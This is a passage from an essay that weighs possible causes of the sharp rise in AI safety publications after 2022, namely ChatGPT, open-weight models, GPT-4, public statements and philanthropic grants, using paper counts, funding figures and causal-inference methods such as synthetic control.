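Comparing parts of the same field can avoid some of these problems. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, used this approach to test whether people visited and edited Wikipedia less because ChatGPT could answer their questions. They started with the 1,000 most-viewed English articles of each month and kept the 2,206 created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, write an article for each title. They then measured how closely the two versions matched and split the articles at the median into similar and dissimilar groups.

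If ChatGPT replaced Wikipedia for some readers, views should have fallen more for similar articles. Among articles up to six months old, similar ones lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to dissimilar ones in the year after ChatGPT's release (standard error 6,900). They also lost about seven monthly edits (standard error 3.7), but this loss is not significant at the 5% level.

Views of similar articles hardly changed, though, and the difference arose mainly because dissimilar articles gained views. This shows an effect of ChatGPT only if similar articles would also have gained views without it. Lyu and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the two groups' views followed similar paths before the release. But the sample always consists of recent articles, so its contents change every month, and a change in the topics people read about could have produced the same result.

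The design is useful for AI safety because different events should affect different topics. ChatGPT's developers trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Research on RLHF therefore had more exposure to ChatGPT than research on interpretability, which studies the internal workings of models. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives arXiv counts for both:

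| Year | RLHF and related methods | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 |

The number of RLHF papers grew by a factor of 6.4 in 2023, and the number of interpretability papers by 1.5. The year before, the factors were 1.7 and 1.2. RLHF accelerated much more, as we would expect if ChatGPT mattered. But the search terms include DPO, a simpler alternative to RLHF that researchers introduced in May 2023, and open-weight models such as LLaMA made both methods easier to study. The result favours causes connected with language models over the public statements, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of ChatGPT from that of LLaMA.

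*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) provides some direct evidence on open-weight models. It used difference-in-differences to estimate how LLaMA's release affected language-model researchers' public contributions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Contributions rose, mainly among academics, but did not change noticeably among industry researchers. We would expect this pattern if free models mattered most to people without a company's resources. But the study measured code contributions, and researchers who share more code may not have moved into safety.

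*Position* (2025) argues that AI companies should have to release small versions of their models. It counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA or its derivatives to study attacks, defences or interpretability. The three conferences accepted 1,215 safety papers from 2023 to 2025, so 60 would be about 5% of them. The true number is probably much higher, because 60 is a minimum, but some of those studies would have gone ahead with another model.

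### Who wrote the additional papers, and about what?

The mix of papers can limit how much of the growth a cause explains directly. Papers connected to a tracked safety organisation or funder rose from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, a 30-fold increase. The other papers rose from 4 to 804, a 201-fold increase, so safety research would have grown much larger even without the connected papers.

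The argument is less conclusive for 2024 alone. The trend for 2019–2023 predicted 166 papers, and the conferences accepted 370. Connected papers would have to make up at least 55% of that year's total to account for the whole difference of 204. About 600 papers in the full dataset had a connection. Subtracting the 150 from 2026 leaves about 450 of the 1,329 papers from 2019 to 2025, or a third. If a third of the 2024 papers had a connection, they would explain at most about 120 of the 204 additional papers, even if dedicated organisations had produced none before.

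Most of those connections are not evidence of grants either. They include authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for their own research. Open Philanthropy, long the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers (5%). The next philanthropic funder appears in ten. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to change the conclusion.

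Changes in funding don't match changes in the number of safety papers well, in either timing or direction. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024. With a lag of one to three years, the peak could have contributed to the jump in papers in 2024, but the decline should have slowed growth soon afterwards. Instead, safety papers doubled in 2025. Interpretability is the largest safety topic at the three conferences, but grants specifically for it totalled only about $1 million. General grants to organisations and fellowships probably supported more of that work. Grants for model evaluations came almost entirely in 2024 and 2025, too late to have supported papers submitted by May 2024.

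Indirect influence is much harder to exclude. A funded group can release a dataset or teach a course that later helps hundreds of people, few of whom would mention the funder. A fellow can become a professor and supervise students who have no connection to the fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. We don't know whether that grant affected ChatGPT, but it shows that grants and new models are not entirely separate explanations.

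The topics of the papers are evidence of researchers' motives. According to Silva and Oduro, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Research on attacking, constraining or testing models rose from 18% to 60% and accounts for about three-fifths of the total increase. They link this change to the spread of chat models. Only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers are about AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. If the extinction statement had inspired most of the new papers, we would expect more work on those subjects. But newcomers who worried about extinction could still have chosen problems that were easier to study and publish.

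### Synthetic control and the problem of one history

No single field closely matches AI safety, but a mixture might. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) describes the synthetic control method, which builds a weighted average of comparison series that follows the main series as closely as possible before the event. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The estimated effect is the difference between the main series and the weighted average after the event.

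With this restriction on the weights, a weighted average of growth rates can't exceed the fastest rate in the mixture, so a combination of ethics, computer vision and web search would fall behind a field growing as quickly as safety even without an event. *Distributional synthetic controls* (2020) warns that a later gap is not evidence of an effect if the match beforehand was poor. An analyst would have to include other young topics that grew just as fast before 2023.

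ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison fields. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) allows for this by estimating the effects on those fields, but its test still relies on some fields that ChatGPT did not affect.

To judge whether a gap is unusual, researchers repeat the analysis, treating each comparison field in turn as the affected one. With J comparison fields, the lowest possible p-value is 1 / (J + 1), which is 0.17 for the five AI subfields. Reaching 0.05 requires 19 fields. The alternative is to permute the time periods. *Synthetic Design* (2021) points out that the simplest version assumes the periods are independent, which is unrealistic for many time series.

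Even a perfect synthetic control would show only that AI safety diverged from other fields at a certain time. ChatGPT, LLaMA, GPT-4 and both public statements fall within six months of each other, and the gap would look the same whichever of them caused it.

Adding more safety series doesn't solve this. The conference counts, the arXiv counts and the staff lists share many of the same people, and the same grants and news affect them all. For k series with equal variance and a correlation of r between each pair, the equivalent number of independent series is:

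k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between series, r, is 0.8, six series provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Even six independent measurements would mainly confirm that the break happened. To separate the effects of the events, we need places or groups that experienced one without the others, or records of why individual people acted.

### Grants, applications and recollections

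Dated records can show what people knew and wanted at the time. A grant decision from October 2022 cannot be a response to ChatGPT, and neither can a paper whose experiments had begun by then. Funders and fellowships also have applications in which people explained why they wanted to work on safety. These documents are rarely public, but an analyst could ask for counts without names.

A document is useful only if its contents are more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose 60% of new applicants in early 2023 would have named ChatGPT if it had caused the break, and 40% would have named it even if it had not, because it was in the news. An application that mentions ChatGPT is only 1.5 times as likely if ChatGPT was the cause. Reading a thousand applications would give a precise percentage that mention ChatGPT, but we would still need to know what percentage to expect without an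 effect. Applications to unrelated programmes in machine learning could provide an estimate.

These findings would count strongly for or against each event:

| Event | Strong evidence for | Strong evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Most new authors chose safety between December 2022 and February 2023, and their applications explain why | Most projects behind the 2024 papers began before December 2022 |
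| GPT-4 | The new projects depend on abilities that GPT-4 had and earlier models lacked | The jump consists mainly of work on smaller models or projects that began before March 2023 |
| Public statements | New authors named the statements in applications from mid-2023, and signing universities grew faster than similar ones that did not sign | The full jump had already appeared in papers due on 28 September 2023 |
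| Open-weight models | Papers that needed downloadable models account for most of the jump | Papers that used only closed models grew just as fast |
| Grants and training | Applicants who narrowly won support published far more safety papers than those who narrowly missed it | The two groups published equally often, and their colleagues did too |

The deadline test in the third row can be run on the public dataset behind the three-conference series, which records each paper's conference. If a jump was already present at ICLR 2024, then under the lags in the first calculation the extinction statement could not have caused it, and GPT-4 would have about a 4% chance of being the cause. ChatGPT, LLaMA and the earlier grants would remain possible causes.

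Comparing applicants who narrowly won support with those who narrowly missed it is especially useful because the two groups should be otherwise alike. But this comparison measures the effect of support on recipients, and would miss the benefit to people who later used their work.

Authors' own accounts are easier to obtain but less reliable. One machine-learning professor recalls that interest in alignment surged from 2020, when large language models made alignment useful, and that worry about extinction spread among researchers in 2021 and especially 2022. If so, attitudes began to change before ChatGPT. The professor also initiated the 2023 extinction statement and credits it with increasing interest further, so this account is not neutral.

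People asked today why they joined the field know which events became famous, and this may influence their answers. A researcher who grew interested over several months in 2022 may remember ChatGPT's release as the moment they decided because the date is easy to recall. Someone influenced by a little-known blog post may have forgotten it. Some people gave their reasons in applications in 2022 or 2023, and asking them again would show how much their accounts have changed.

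Histories of the field can have a similar bias. The timeline in *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 82 events other than grants from 2024 to mid-2026, compared with 33 from 2022 and 2023. The paper attributes part of the increase to a more detailed search of recent years. A timeline like this offers more possible causes for a recent break than for an old one.
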